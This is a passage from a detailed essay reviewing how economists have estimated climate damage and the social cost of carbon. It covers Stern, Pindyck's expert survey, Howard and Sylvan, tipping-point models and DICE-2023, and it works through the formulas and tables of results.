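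This partly answers Nordhaus's objection, because a modeller can justify strong policy without a low δ by keeping Nordhaus's δ and changing the assumptions about growth and damage. But those assumptions may be no better. Dietz and Stern call the 5% share for productivity relatively conservative, but Moyer and colleagues had tried shares from 1 to 100%, and no data settle the choice. The high damage function also raises losses at moderate temperatures, to about 5% at 2.5°C against 1.7% in the standard version, so part of its effect on the price comes from these losses rather than from catastrophe.

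Dietz and Stern admit that there is very little evidence for some of their numbers, but add that the standard ones are no better supported. They also warn against taking the highest carbon prices literally, because DICE includes no cost for changing the energy system quickly. In the most pessimistic version, the best policy would have cut emissions by 48% in 2015.

Dietz and Stern's result seems to contradict Pindyck's earlier finding that it made little difference whether damage reduced growth or the level of output. The results probably differ because Pindyck matched his growth effect to an assumed loss of GDP in 2100, so the total loss by that date could not change much. Dietz and Stern kept the damage in each period the same and let part of it accumulate, which makes the total loss larger.

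### Nordhaus's placeholders

In a private message that Stern printed with permission, Nordhaus wrote that there was not enough evidence to extrapolate the damage function reliably above 3°C. Modellers need some figure for damages above that temperature, just as they need one for future GDP, but he called such figures "placeholders subject to further research". He advised users to vary them and see how much the result changes.

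When Dietz and Stern changed the damage functions, the carbon price roughly doubled. The American government had left those functions unchanged when it calculated the social cost of carbon, so it used Nordhaus's placeholders in the official price of carbon as if they were estimates.

### Better models or no models

In a 2016 article in *Nature*, Stern went further. He doubted that repairing the existing models would be enough and wanted economists to try other types. In one type, random shocks hit output or climate damage, and the modeller works out how people plan for them. Another type, called agent-based, simulates many households and firms that follow simple rules, without assuming that the economy as a whole behaves sensibly.

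He also argued that economists got the cost of climate policy wrong. The IPCC had reported that policies giving a good chance of staying below 2°C would reduce world consumption in 2100 by between 2.9 and 11.4%. That loss was measured against a future in which people keep burning fossil fuels and the economy grows undisturbed, which Stern thinks is unrealistic. He said economists also mostly ignored the benefit of cleaner air and underestimated how fast clean technology gets cheaper as engineers gain experience. These complaints also apply to the detailed energy models, which the dispute over damage functions does not affect.

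Stern and Pindyck both say that economists invented the damage functions, and both think the official SCC is probably too low but better than zero. Pindyck would drop the large models and ask experts directly how likely a few catastrophes are. Stern wants more models of more kinds, and more judgement in using them. He likes the economist Frank Hahn's remark that "a model is just a sentence in an argument." He would also stop converting everything into dollars, so that a government sees deaths as a separate figure. During China's famine of 1958 to 1962, for example, recorded GDP fell by 4 to 5% a year, while 20 to 30 million people or more died.

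The rebuilt DICE supports Stern on one point and Pindyck on another. It gave a carbon price and an emissions path for every set of assumptions, which Pindyck's list of catastrophes cannot do without some model of how emissions change the risk. But the price ranged from $19 to $90 depending on choices that Dietz and Stern could not test, which fits Pindyck's criticism that modellers could get almost any result they wanted. A new generation of models would have the same problem unless somebody also found evidence about what happens to an economy at 4°C.

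## 2015 to 2019: The defence of the models and Pindyck's expert survey

Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argued that "close to useless" was too generous a description of the models, because they also give policymakers a false impression of scientific knowledge. The *Review of Environmental Economics and Policy* published his paper in 2017 alongside two defences of the models. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, examined how American agencies had used the SCC and recommended keeping the models and improving them. According to Metcalf and Stock, Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, attributed the uncertainty mostly to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge, not to the models themselves.

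The two sides were closer on catastrophe than this suggests. Weyant thought IAMs needed much more research before they could deal credibly with catastrophic risk. Metcalf and Stock had no strong view on whether economists should estimate the cost of catastrophe inside the models or separately. The two sides disagreed mainly about what a government should use in the meantime.

### A regulator has to use some number

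Metcalf and Stock conclude that an agency that declines to choose a value for cutting CO2 is in practice choosing zero. In 2006 the agency that sets American fuel economy standards put no value on cutting CO2 because it considered the harm too uncertain to price. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2014 a judge in Colorado cancelled a coal lease because the Bureau of Land Management had left greenhouse gases out of its analysis of the lease's costs and benefits, and he pointed out that it could have used the government's social cost of carbon.

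Pindyck agrees that governments need an SCC, but he thinks a bad model can be worse than none, because people trust results that come from a computer. His example is the "Limits to Growth" controversy of the 1970s, when computer models supported the claim that the world would soon run out of raw materials. In his view, the models merely attached numbers to a weak argument. The argument left out the effect of rising prices, which lead people to use less of a scarce material and look for substitutes.

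The court rulings exclude an SCC of zero, but they do not show that the number has to come from an IAM. The choice of number had also not mattered much so far, since the SCC had never been the deciding factor in a major American regulation, as far as Metcalf and Stock knew.

### Equations that others can check

Once a modeller has written an equation down, other people can find the mistakes in it. The 2013 correction to FUND, for example, fixed heating savings that had grown without limit. Metcalf and Stock wanted to make such corrections routine, with new estimates every five years or so and regular reviews by the National Academy of Sciences. They also expected new research to improve the damage functions. One study they cite combined property values, elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate what higher seas would cost the American East Coast.

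Pindyck replies that outsiders can hardly check a large model in practice, because it has many equations, sometimes poorly documented, and their interactions are even harder to follow. This describes PAGE and FUND better than DICE, which Nordhaus posts on his website and several of his critics have rebuilt. Pindyck's earlier objection about missing data at high temperatures is stronger, and Metcalf and Stock themselves say that new data can improve the estimates only for the fairly small changes experienced so far.

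### Finding out which assumptions matter

Models can also show researchers where better evidence would make the most difference. In 2009 a committee of the National Research Council reviewed the published estimates, and Metcalf and Stock reproduce its summary of the SCC per tonne of CO2:

| Discount rate | Relatively low damage | Higher damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $10 | $100 |
| 3% | $3 | $30 |
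| 4.5% | $1 | $10 |

Moving from low to higher damage multiplies the SCC by ten, and so does lowering the discount rate from 4.5% to 1.5%.

Pindyck thinks the models are hardly needed to estimate the SCC, because once you decide on the discount rate, "you pretty much have an estimate of the SCC", whichever model you use. But the table shows that damage matters as much as the discount rate, and in the government's 2010 results PAGE gave $30 and FUND $6 at the same rate of 3%. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his own view that the SCC depends mainly on the chance of catastrophe.

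Pindyck is more convincing about Monte Carlo analysis, which modellers often offer as the answer to uncertainty. If damage rises with the cube of temperature, a modeller who draws thousands of random coefficients for a formula that uses the square will never discover it. But he goes too far when he says that the exercise teaches us nothing. The random runs of PAGE2002 showed that a few cases with steep damage could determine the whole result, although they could not show how likely steep damage was.

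### The modeller as the expert

Defenders of IAMs also argue that anyone who estimates the SCC by judgement has some model in mind, and would do better to make it explicit. Pindyck answers that the equations in an IAM are already expert judgement, but only the modeller's. He would rather ask many experts and put their answers into a calculation that everyone can follow.

Metcalf and Stock doubted that a panel of experts would work. Pindyck had written that experts could base their opinions on IAMs if they wished, but Metcalf and Stock understood him to mean that panel members could not use them, which would exclude many of the people who know most about the subject. They also worried about politics, which is a more serious objection because governments usually pick panels to represent a range of views. An anonymous survey of hundreds of researchers mostly avoids that problem, but nobody can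 ask a respondent why they answered 30% rather than 3%.

### Pindyck's survey

*The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018) reports such a survey; the journal version followed in 2019. Pindyck searched for publications on climate change from the previous ten years, kept the most cited tenth in each of five research areas, and emailed 6,833 of their authors in spring 2016. About 1,000 replied. He discarded about 400 replies as incomplete or nonsensical and then removed outliers, which left 534. Climate scientists outnumbered economists by almost two to one.

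Respondents first estimated how fast emissions would grow over the next 50 years if governments took no further steps. They then gave the probabilities that climate change would reduce world GDP in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, compared with a world without climate change. These losses included harm to health, ecosystems and social order. Pindyck also asked for the most likely loss in 2066 and in 2150, the right discount rate, and the growth rate of emissions that would bring the chance of a 20% loss close to zero. He did not ask how much the planet would warm, because he defines catastrophe by the size of the loss.

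From the answers he calculates an average SCC:

SCC = B / ΔE

B is the present value of the output saved by ruling out losses of 20% or more, and ΔE is the total cut in emissions needed to do it. In full,

B = β × Y × (L0 − L1) / [(R − g)(R + β − g)(1 − e^(−50β))]

ΔE = (m0 − m1) × E / [(R − m0)(R − m1)]

Y is world GDP today and E is this year's emissions. L0 is the average loss expected in 50 years without new policy, and L1 is the average loss once catastrophe is impossible. The growth rate of emissions is m0 without new policy and m1 with it. R is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of GDP, and β sets how quickly damage builds up over time.

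### A worked example

Pindyck illustrates the formula with an imaginary expert who gives these probabilities for the loss of GDP in 50 years:

| Loss | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

The average loss, L0, is 5.1%. Without the last two outcomes it falls to 2.3%, so ruling out catastrophe saves 2.8% of GDP in year 50. With Y at $75 trillion, β at 0.01, g at 2% and R at 4%, B comes to $89 trillion.

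Suppose that preventing catastrophe means changing the growth of emissions from plus 2% to minus 2% a year. Emissions are 33 billion tonnes today, so

ΔE = 0.04 × 33 billion / (0.02 × 0.06) = 1,100 billion tonnes

and the SCC is $89 trillion divided by 1,100 billion tonnes, or $81 a tonne.

The SCC is proportional to the chance of catastrophe. This expert puts that chance at 9%, and doubling it to 18% with everything else unchanged would double the SCC to about $161. The discount rate matters much less. Raising it from 2.5% to 6% cuts B from $712 trillion to $27 trillion, but the SCC only falls from $121 to $65, because Pindyck discounts the future cuts in emissions as well as the benefits. He justifies this by assuming that the cost of cutting a tonne stays constant, so a later cut costs less in present value.

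The example also casts doubt on Pindyck's claim that ordinary warming hardly affects the SCC. When he sets the probability of the two catastrophic outcomes to zero and assumes that emissions must fall by 5% a year to prevent the remaining damage, he still gets an SCC of $55, compared with the government's figure of roughly $40 at the time. Metcalf and Stock had warned against looking only at catastrophe, because ordinary warming will probably do serious economic harm, especially in poor countries.

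### $80 or $200?

Pindyck fitted three probability distributions to the survey answers, one with a thin tail, one with a fat tail and one in between. The ranges below show the lowest and highest SCC from the three distributions.

| Respondents | Number | SCC per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| All, without the top and bottom 5% of answers | 534 | $209–295 |
| The confident ones among them | 230 | $108–138 |
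| All, without the top and bottom 10% | 409 | $147–243 |
| The confident ones among them | 212 | $67–86 |

Confident respondents are those who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5. Pindyck sums up the results as $200 or more for all respondents and $80 to $100 for confident respondents with outliers excluded, and he leaves readers to choose between the two.

The figures are high because respondents gave high probabilities of extreme losses. Taken together, the 534 respondents put the chance of losing at least a fifth of GDP by 2066 at about 26%. In the worked example, a 26% chance of catastrophe would give an SCC of about $233. Confident respondents gave about the same estimate of the most likely loss as the others but thought extreme losses less probable.

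The formula averages catastrophe in, as DICE did, but omits the premium for risk that Nordhaus and Boyer added, which lowers these figures. It also raises them by letting losses grow beyond 100% of output. With the average answers of all 534 respondents, a 50% loss in 2066 becomes a total loss by about 2123 and eventually reaches more than four times world output. At their average discount rate of 2.9%, almost 30% of the benefit of preventing such a loss comes from losses above 100% of output, which are impossible.

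### Average and marginal cost

The government's SCC is a marginal cost, the harm from emitting one more tonne, whereas Pindyck's is the average benefit per tonne of a very large cut in emissions. Metcalf and Stock state the standard rule that a carbon tax should equal the marginal figure.

Suppose that cutting a billion tonnes prevents harm worth $150 a tonne, the next billion prevents $80 a tonne, and a third prevents only $10. The average is $80. If the third billion costs $60 a tonne to cut, firms facing a tax of $80 will cut it rather than pay the tax, and society will spend $60 a tonne to prevent $10 of harm.

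Pindyck replies that the marginal SCC gives the right tax only if emissions follow the best possible path now and in future, which they do not. The marginal SCC also changes every year, whereas an average can guide policy for decades. And no expert could say what one extra tonne would do, so a survey cannot measure the marginal SCC directly.

The average is useful for deciding whether a whole programme is worth having. In the worked example, the programme does more good than harm if its cuts cost less than $81 a tonne on average. But a government cannot use the average to decide whether a smaller programme would be better, or what tax to charge. Pindyck's main comparison is between a marginal figure, the government's $40, and an average one, his own $80 to $300. The survey did not test whether each extra tonne does more harm than the last. If it does, the marginal SCC without new policy would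 be even higher than his average.

### Putting the experts' answers into DICE

Peter Howard and Derek Sylvan of New York University used a survey to repair an IAM instead of replacing it. They sent it to 1,103 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals since 1994, and 365 completed it. In *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (2016), they say that abandoning IAMs "throws the baby out with the bath water", because experts would then have to work out in their heads how emissions cause warming and how warming causes economic loss.

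They asked for the most likely loss of GDP if the world warms by 3°C by 2090. The mean answer was 10.2% and the median 5.5%. The models that the government used gave much lower losses at 3°C: about 2.4% in DICE, 1.1% in PAGE and roughly zero in FUND. The mean answer for the chance of losing a quarter of world income or more, indefinitely, was 22%, and the median was 10%. (For the same question in Nordhaus's 1994 survey, Howard and Sylvan report a mean of 4.8%. Nordhaus and Boyer's 0.6% was therefore probably an average without the extreme answers.)

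Howard and Sylvan used the 10.2% to set a new coefficient for the damage function in DICE, which raised the SCC for 2015 from $23 to $113. When they added the chance of catastrophe, by drawing the loss at 3°C at random 1,000 times, the SCC rose to $197. Most respondents also preferred a lower discount rate than the one in DICE. Their median answer of 2% would have raised the SCC more than fivefold even with the original damage function.

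The survey changed the height of the damage curve at 3°C but not its shape. The assumption that damage rises with the square of temperature still came from Nordhaus, so the new function is no better supported than his at 6°C, where it gives a loss of 41%. It also treats all damage as a reduction in the level of output, not in its growth rate, although more than three-quarters of respondents thought climate change would slow long-term growth (Howard and Sylvan, 2015, *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change*).

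DICE also could not handle the worst answers, because it gave unrealistic results when the loss at 3°C was more than about 80 to 90% of GDP. Howard and Sylvan therefore kept only thin-tailed distributions, which rarely produce such losses, so the $197 figure leaves out much of the extreme risk that the experts' answers might imply.

### Do experts know what the models do not?

Experts can take account of things that no modeller has put into an equation, such as war or mass migration. The surveys also show that the builders of the three models were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. If the modellers' judgement counts as evidence, so does that of hundreds of other researchers, and their answers suggest that the standard damage functions underestimated the damage even at 3°C.

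It is much less clear that the experts know the probability of a catastrophe. Pindyck calculated an SCC for each respondent who had given complete answers, using a 3% discount rate for all. About a third were below $100, many were between $100 and $700, and a few were as high as $1,800. The average was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. Judging the chance of losing a fifth of GDP requires understanding both the climate and the economy, and few people are expert in both.

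Some respondents' answers were inconsistent. Howard and Sylvan give the example of someone who thinks the most likely loss is 30% but sees only a 10% chance of losing more than 25%. They had to drop about a quarter of the responses from one calculation because of such inconsistencies.

Averaging many answers helps if the mistakes cancel out. Howard and Sylvan cite research in which a group's average forecast was more accurate than those of individual experts, for example on peak rainfall runoff and changes in the American economy. But people who have read the same few damage studies may make the same mistakes. Errors about small probabilities are also lopsided, as Pindyck notes, because nobody can give an answer below zero. A person who should say 2% can easily say 20%, which is 18 points too high, but no answer can be more than 2 points too low.

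Pindyck's survey method may also have influenced the answers. Only about 9% of the people he contacted gave usable replies, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. He suggested in the questionnaire that emissions might grow by about 2% a year without new policy, and the average answer was 2.3%. At that rate, yearly emissions would more than triple by 2066. The respondents were therefore probably describing a hotter world than climate modellers now expect.

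Keeping only the confident respondents does not solve these problems. Howard and Sylvan cite research in which people who considered themselves well informed, or whose peers did, were not necessarily more accurate. So there is little reason to prefer $80 to $200. They suggest adding questions whose answers researchers can check later, and giving more weight to respondents who do well on them. This would show who is good at forecasting ordinary events, but nobody can yet check a forecast of climate catastrophe. Surveys about AI catastrophe have the same problem.

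## 2016 to 2024: Tipping points are added to the models

Nordhaus counted catastrophe in DICE as a steady loss of output, and Hope made it occur at random in some runs of PAGE. Neither model requires a policymaker to weigh a danger that may or may not lie ahead. Around 2012, economists began to build models that do. Instead of a general catastrophe, these models have tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. The policymaker has to choose a carbon tax without knowing where the thresholds are.

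### Choosing a tax with hidden thresholds

*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) added three tipping points to DICE-2007, each of which permanently changes the climate or the damage it does. The first raises climate sensitivity from 3 to 5°C, because warming has released stored methane or melted ice that used to reflect sunlight. The second halves the rate at which CO2 leaves the atmosphere, because oceans, soils and plants absorb less carbon. The third makes damage rise with the cube of temperature instead of the square, for example because a collapsing ice sheet has raised sea levels.

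Lemoine and Traeger assume that each threshold is equally likely to lie at any temperature between the warming so far and 7.8°C. If the planet warms from T₁ to T₂ in the next period, the chance of crossing a given threshold is

h = (T₂ − T₁) / (7.8 − T₁)

If warming rises from 1.4 to 1.6°C, h is 0.2/6.4, or 3.1%, and the chance of crossing at least one of the three thresholds is 9.1%. The same rise from 4°C gives 5.3% for each threshold. The risk grows because the planner learns that no threshold lies at the temperatures the planet has already passed safely, so the remaining probability is spread over a shorter range.

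If warming stops, h falls to zero. This simplifies the calculation but is optimistic, because a real ice sheet may respond to a temperature long after it is reached.

Lemoine and Traeger also chose the limit of 7.8°C, to make a planner in 2005 expect the first tipping point at 2.5°C. The range starts at about 0.7°C, the warming by 2005, and the lowest of three such thresholds lies, on average, a quarter of the way up it, at about 2.5°C.

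To find the best tax, they worked backwards. They first found the best policy for a world that has crossed all three thresholds, then for worlds that have crossed two, then one, and finally for the present world. The cost of tipping is therefore the welfare that people lose even when they respond to the new climate as well as they can. These are the best carbon taxes for 2015, per tonne of CO2:

| Possible tipping points | Tax in 2015 |
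|---|---|
| None | $5.70 |
| Weaker absorption of carbon | $6.80 |
| Higher climate sensitivity | $7.20 |
| Steeper damage | $8.10 |
| All three | $11 |

The three tipping points together add about 5% more to the tax than the sum of their separate effects. By 2050 the interaction adds 30%, and the tax is $29.70 instead of $15.30. Peak warming under the best policy falls from almost 4°C to just below 3°C. The published version, *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), has much the same results and also finds that tipping points raise the cost of delaying the best policy until mid-century by nearly 150%.

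The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds because it is measured against a version of DICE with no catastrophe in it. Lemoine and Traeger had first removed the allowance for catastrophe that Nordhaus built into DICE-2007, which made up about half of the damage at 1°C. With that allowance left in, Nordhaus had recommended a tax of $25 for 2050, not far below their $29.70. The comparison is rough, because they also simplified the climate equations. But it suggests that an average allowance can come fairly close to the right tax when the tipping points are moderate, as these three are, since none of them suddenly removes a large part of world output.

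Cai, Lenton and Lontzek (2016), in *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction*, found a far larger effect. In their version of DICE, crossing one tipping point makes some of the others more likely. Including these risks raises the SCC from $15 to $116, and the best policy ends emissions by mid-century and keeps warming below 1.5°C.

Besides adding tipping points, however, they gave policymakers what they considered realistic preferences about uncertainty. In DICE, raising η to reflect fear of disaster also means discounting a richer future more heavily. Cai (2020), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, describes related models that separate risk aversion from this discounting. In those models, more risk aversion always raises the SCC when the climate may tip, but can lower it when only economic growth is uncertain. The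 increase from $15 to $116 therefore reflects the combined effect of tipping points and attitudes to risk.

Cai also warns that averaging the taxes from many Monte Carlo runs, as Roughgarden and Schneider did, can give very biased answers, because the planner in each run faces no uncertainty.

### Eight tipping points from published studies

Lemoine and Traeger chose the consequences of tipping themselves. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner instead collected published models of eight tipping points and combined them in one IAM. The eight reach the economy by different routes:

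| Tipping point | How it does harm |
|---|---|
| Thawing permafrost, release of methane from the sea bed, dieback of the Amazon | More greenhouse gas, so more warming |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice | Less reflected sunlight, so more warming |
| Melting of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | Higher seas |
| Slowing of the Atlantic currents | Different temperatures in different countries |
| Changes in the Indian monsoon | More droughts and floods in India |

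Dietz, Rising and colleagues estimate in their main analysis that the eight tipping points together raise the SCC by about 25%, with roughly a one in ten chance that they more than double it. Sea-bed methane and permafrost raise it most. They think most of their figures are probably underestimates, because researchers had not yet modelled some tipping points, some of the ways they interact and some of the harm they do.

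The 25% increase doesn't refute the eightfold one, because the two calculations differ in how they treat both risk and tipping points. But it shows how much the result depends on the scientific models used as inputs. If a published study models permafrost as a slow extra source of carbon, an IAM based on that study will do the same. Stern's complaint about omissions in the scientific models therefore applies here too.

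### Did Nordhaus misread the tipping-point survey?

The harshest criticism of how economists treated tipping points came from a group that included the economist Steve Keen and the climate scientist Timothy Lenton, who had also worked on the $116 estimate. In their 2021 paper, *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, they accuse Nordhaus of misrepresenting a 2008 survey of tipping points by Lenton and others.

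In *The Climate Casino* (2013), Nordhaus wrote that Lenton's survey found "no critical tipping elements with a time horizon less than 300 years" until warming reached at least 3°C. In the DICE manual, he wrote that a smooth quadratic damage function was consistent with the survey. Keen and colleagues compared these statements with the survey itself. It put the threshold for Arctic summer sea ice at 0.5 to 2°C and for the Greenland ice sheet at 1 to 2°C, and named both as the greatest threats. It also warned that at least five other parts of the climate system could have a nearby tipping point, and that "smooth projections of global change" might give society a false sense of security.

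Nordhaus has a partial defence on Greenland. The survey did say that the ice would take more than 300 years to melt completely, and he may have meant only that. The speed of the melting matters a great deal to an economist who discounts the future. Keen and colleagues reply that 300 years is how long the change takes once it has begun, not how long people have before they trigger it. They are right that a reader of Nordhaus's sentence could easily confuse the two. A government deciding on emissions needs to know when the loss becomes unavoidable, even if most of the water arrives later.

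Sea ice is a clearer case. The survey said that its threshold might be very close and that the change could happen well within this century, which contradicts Nordhaus's summary unless "critical" excludes sea ice. Keen and colleagues found a possible reason for excluding it. In a note, Nordhaus cited another table, in which Lenton ranked sea ice as the most likely of eight elements to tip but the lowest in impact. Lenton had explained there that the rankings were relative and that most of the impacts would be high on an absolute scale. So Nordhaus had some basis for his view, but he presented it as the survey's finding when it was his own.

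Nordhaus's claim in the DICE manual is the hardest to defend. Lenton's survey warns against smooth projections, so it can't support leaving thresholds out. It doesn't show that the quadratic function is wrong either, because it was about physical changes, and a sudden change in ice need not cause a sudden fall in GDP. Nordhaus needed evidence about economic damage, which the survey didn't provide.

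Keen and colleagues make mistakes of their own. They describe the cost of catastrophe in Nordhaus's earlier models as an estimate for the shutdown of the Atlantic currents, with a probability of 0.6% at 3°C. But Nordhaus had asked his experts about any event that would cost a quarter of world income, and he and Boyer doubled the probability before using it. Keen and colleagues also say that Lenton later showed tipping points can multiply the SCC by more than eight. They presumably mean the result of Cai, Lenton and Lontzek, who reported a slightly smaller increase and attributed it partly to policymakers' preferences.

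### Are the damage estimates absurdly low?

Keen and colleagues also point out that Nordhaus reduced his damage estimates as the evidence of danger grew. The coefficient on the square of temperature fell from 0.00284 in the 2008 version to 0.00267 in 2013, 0.00236 in 2017 and 0.00227 in 2018. With the 2018 coefficient, 3°C of warming costs 2% of output and 6°C costs 8%.

Keen and colleagues contrast this with research on the limits of life. One study they cite estimates that 3.8°C of warming would make Jakarta's heat and humidity permanently fatal, and that 5.5°C would give New York 55 deadly days a year. Another estimates that 4.5°C would shrink the area in which life could exist by at least 40%. Like Weitzman's evidence about heat, these findings do not include an estimate of lost GDP. People in New York could spend the 55 days indoors, at some cost. But it is hard to believe that an economy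 would lose only 8% of its output under such conditions. Keen and colleagues are right that anyone who uses the figure should explain how the rest of the economy would keep producing.

Keen and colleagues argue that economists arrived at small estimates of climate damage partly by assuming that industries not exposed to the weather are safe from climate change. Nordhaus used this method for his first estimate, 0.25% of national income, and they say that 11 of the 18 studies in the IPCC's 2014 report used it too.

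They go too far in claiming that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse however high the damage. Ackerman's group had to remove two built-in limits, but with steep enough damage, consumption then fell below its starting level. Dietz and Stern also found that living standards could fall in a modified DICE. The claim is fairer as a criticism of the standard version, in which growth continues whatever happens to the climate.

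Keen and colleagues conclude that economists' damage estimates are unscientific and that nobody should use DICE to assess the economic risks of climate change. A defender could answer that Nordhaus fitted DICE's low damage coefficient to dozens of published studies.

### Two summaries of the same research

Nordhaus and Moffat (2017), in *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, set out the review behind that coefficient. They first checked an earlier survey by Tol and found that 10 of its 21 estimates were wrong or impossible to reproduce. They then fitted a damage curve to 36 estimates from 27 studies. Their preferred curve gives a loss of 1.63% at 3°C. They increased this by a quarter to account for damage that the studies leave out, which gives losses of 2.04% at 3°C and 8.2% at 6°C.

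In the same year, Howard and Sterner (2017) used many of the same studies in *Few and Not So Far Between* and estimated a loss of 7 to 8% at 3°C of warming, or 9 to 10% when they included catastrophic damage.

| | Nordhaus and Moffat | Howard and Sterner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates in the preferred analysis | 36 | 21, all for 4°C or less |
| Estimates repeated from earlier work | Mostly given a low weight | Dropped |
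| Studies that count only market losses | Treated like the others | Measured separately |
| Loss at 3°C | 2% | 7–8%, or 9–10% with catastrophe |
| Shape of the curve | Square, after testing others | Square, by assumption |

Repeated estimates were a serious problem in this literature. Of the 13 studies that Nordhaus had used to set damage in DICE-2013, five were his own and four came from the other two leading modellers. When Howard and Sterner dropped estimates that updated or copied earlier ones, but changed nothing else, their estimate of ordinary damage rose by 81%. Nordhaus and Moffat gave most outdated estimates a weight of 0.1 to allow for repetition, so it explains less of the gap between the two reviews than the 81% increase suggests.

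Nordhaus and Moffat's treatment of incomplete studies probably matters more. Many studies count only losses that show up in markets and leave out harm to health and nature. In Howard and Sterner's preferred analysis, those studies on average find almost no damage, apart from a small effect on productivity. Averaging them with complete studies therefore lowers the result, and adding 25% is unlikely to make up the difference. Nordhaus and Moffat say their figures are probably underestimates. Their review also relied more on judgement. They chose the weights themselves, and gave only 0.1 to a study of climate and happiness that implied a loss of 17.8% at 4°C, because they thought its methods were poor. Howard and Sterner left that study out because it measures what people would have to receive to accept a worse climate, not what they would pay to avoid it.

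The two reviews differ even more in how they deal with extreme warming. Nordhaus and Moffat estimated the exponent from the data and got 1.15, which would make the damage curve almost a straight line. They concluded that the studies provide strong evidence against a sharp threshold or a steep curve. But they also write that the research contains "virtually no information" on this question, and their data support this. Most of the estimates are for 2 to 4°C, a range in which a straight line and a steep curve can look alike. Nine of the 36 estimates come from running three IAMs, including PAGE and FUND, at three temperatures each, and the builders of those models had chosen the curve's shape in advance. The exponent of 1.15 therefore partly reflects economists' assumptions.

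Howard and Sterner's estimate of catastrophic damage is no firmer. In their preferred analysis, catastrophe adds damage of about 2% of GDP at 3°C, but the margin of error is larger than the estimate, so the data are compatible with zero. The effect becomes statistically significant only when they include five estimates for warming above 4°C. Two of those are Weitzman's assumed losses of 50% at 6°C and 99% at 12°C, which he had never claimed to derive from data. Nordhaus and Moffat left Weitzman's figures out and found no sign of catastrophe, but most of the studies they reviewed had not looked for it.

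The comparison is more useful for moderate warming. Howard and Sterner's estimate is more convincing at 3°C, because they separate complete studies from incomplete ones and their result is close to the 10.2% average in Howard and Sylvan's survey. Using their estimate in DICE-2013 raises the SCC for 2015 from $22 to between $68 and $83. Including catastrophic damages raises it to between $97 and $113.

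### What is in the 3.12%

Barrage and Nordhaus added tipping points to DICE in 2023. They built the loss at 3°C from three parts and again assumed that damage rises with the square of temperature:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

The column for 6°C below follows from that assumption.

| Part | Loss at 3°C | Implied loss at 6°C |
|---|---|---|
| Published damage studies | 1.62% | 6.5% |
| Tipping points | 1.00% | 4.0% |
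| Judgement about everything else | 0.50% | 2.0% |
| Total | 3.12% | 12.5% |

The first part is almost identical to the 1.63% in Nordhaus and Moffat's review, although Barrage and Nordhaus say it rose from 1.22% in the previous version, which doesn't match that review. The third part is slightly larger than the old 25% addition. Nearly all of the increase from the 2017 figure of 2.04% therefore comes from tipping points. Barrage and Nordhaus also say that the damage coefficient has almost doubled since DICE-2016, but according to the earlier coefficients that Keen and colleagues list, it rose by about half.

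The 1% for tipping points comes from the study by Dietz, Rising and colleagues. DICE-2023 again treats it as a loss of output that varies smoothly with temperature. The model has no threshold or irreversible change, so the damage from tipping would shrink if the planet cooled. It also leaves out the one in ten chance of a doubled SCC, because it uses only a central figure.

Barrage and Nordhaus add the 0.5% to account for impacts that researchers cannot yet quantify, recent work missing from their review, and uncertainty. The adjustment would have to cover the loss of species, ocean acidification, extreme weather and social unrest, which the published studies generally omit, as well as any losses from war and mass migration. At 3°C, it is half the amount added for tipping points.

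They "put a warning label" on the formula for large temperature increases. They set it using estimates for 1 to 4°C, and they consider this enough because warming stays in that range for the first hundred years in their scenarios. In their baseline, which continues present policies, warming reaches 3.8°C in 2100 and 5.4°C in 2150. The later damage therefore comes from the part of the curve that carries the warning. (The baseline is also hotter in 2100 than the hottest scenario that climate modellers now use.)

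### How the recommendation changed

In DICE-2016, Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon (SCC) for 2015 at $31 in 2010 dollars, and warming under the best policy reached about 3.5°C by 2100. In DICE-2023, the baseline SCC for 2020 is $61 in 2019 dollars, and warming under the best policy is limited to 2.7°C. Because the two SCCs are for different years and in different dollars, the real increase is smaller than it looks.

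Tipping points are only one cause. Barrage and Nordhaus also lowered the average discount rate for this century from 4.2% to 3.9%, rebuilt the model's carbon cycle and let its policymakers cut other greenhouse gases as well as industrial CO2. They leave measuring the contribution of each change to later research.

They did test other assumptions about damage and discounting, which had large effects:

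| Best policy in DICE-2023 | SCC for 2020 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard assumptions | $53 | 2.7°C |
| Loss of 9% at 3°C | $132 | 1.9°C |
| Discount rate of 2% | $170 | 2.2°C |
| Discount rate of 1% | $429 | 1.9°C |

The 9% is their reading of Howard and Sterner's results. They have reservations about how that review selected and treated its studies, but call the figure a reasonable and more pessimistic view of the research. The optimal policy in DICE once allowed 3.5°C of warming. If 3°C of warming costs 9% of output instead of 3%, the optimal policy keeps warming below 2°C, in line with the Paris Agreement. This result uses Nordhaus's own discount rate and doesn't require a steep damage curve or a sudden threshold.

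### How much of the criticism this answers

DICE-2023 includes the tipping points that Nordhaus was criticized for leaving out, and it ends the run of falling damage estimates. It does not address Stern's objection about growth, because productivity in the model still rises on a fixed path regardless of the climate. Barrage and Nordhaus concede Pindyck's point about high temperatures in their warning, but they do not resolve it.

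Lemoine and Traeger's carbon tax estimates suggest that averaging the risk of tipping into a smooth charge does little harm if tipping makes the climate moderately worse. The averaging would matter much more if tipping could ruin the economy, because risk aversion would then multiply the cost.

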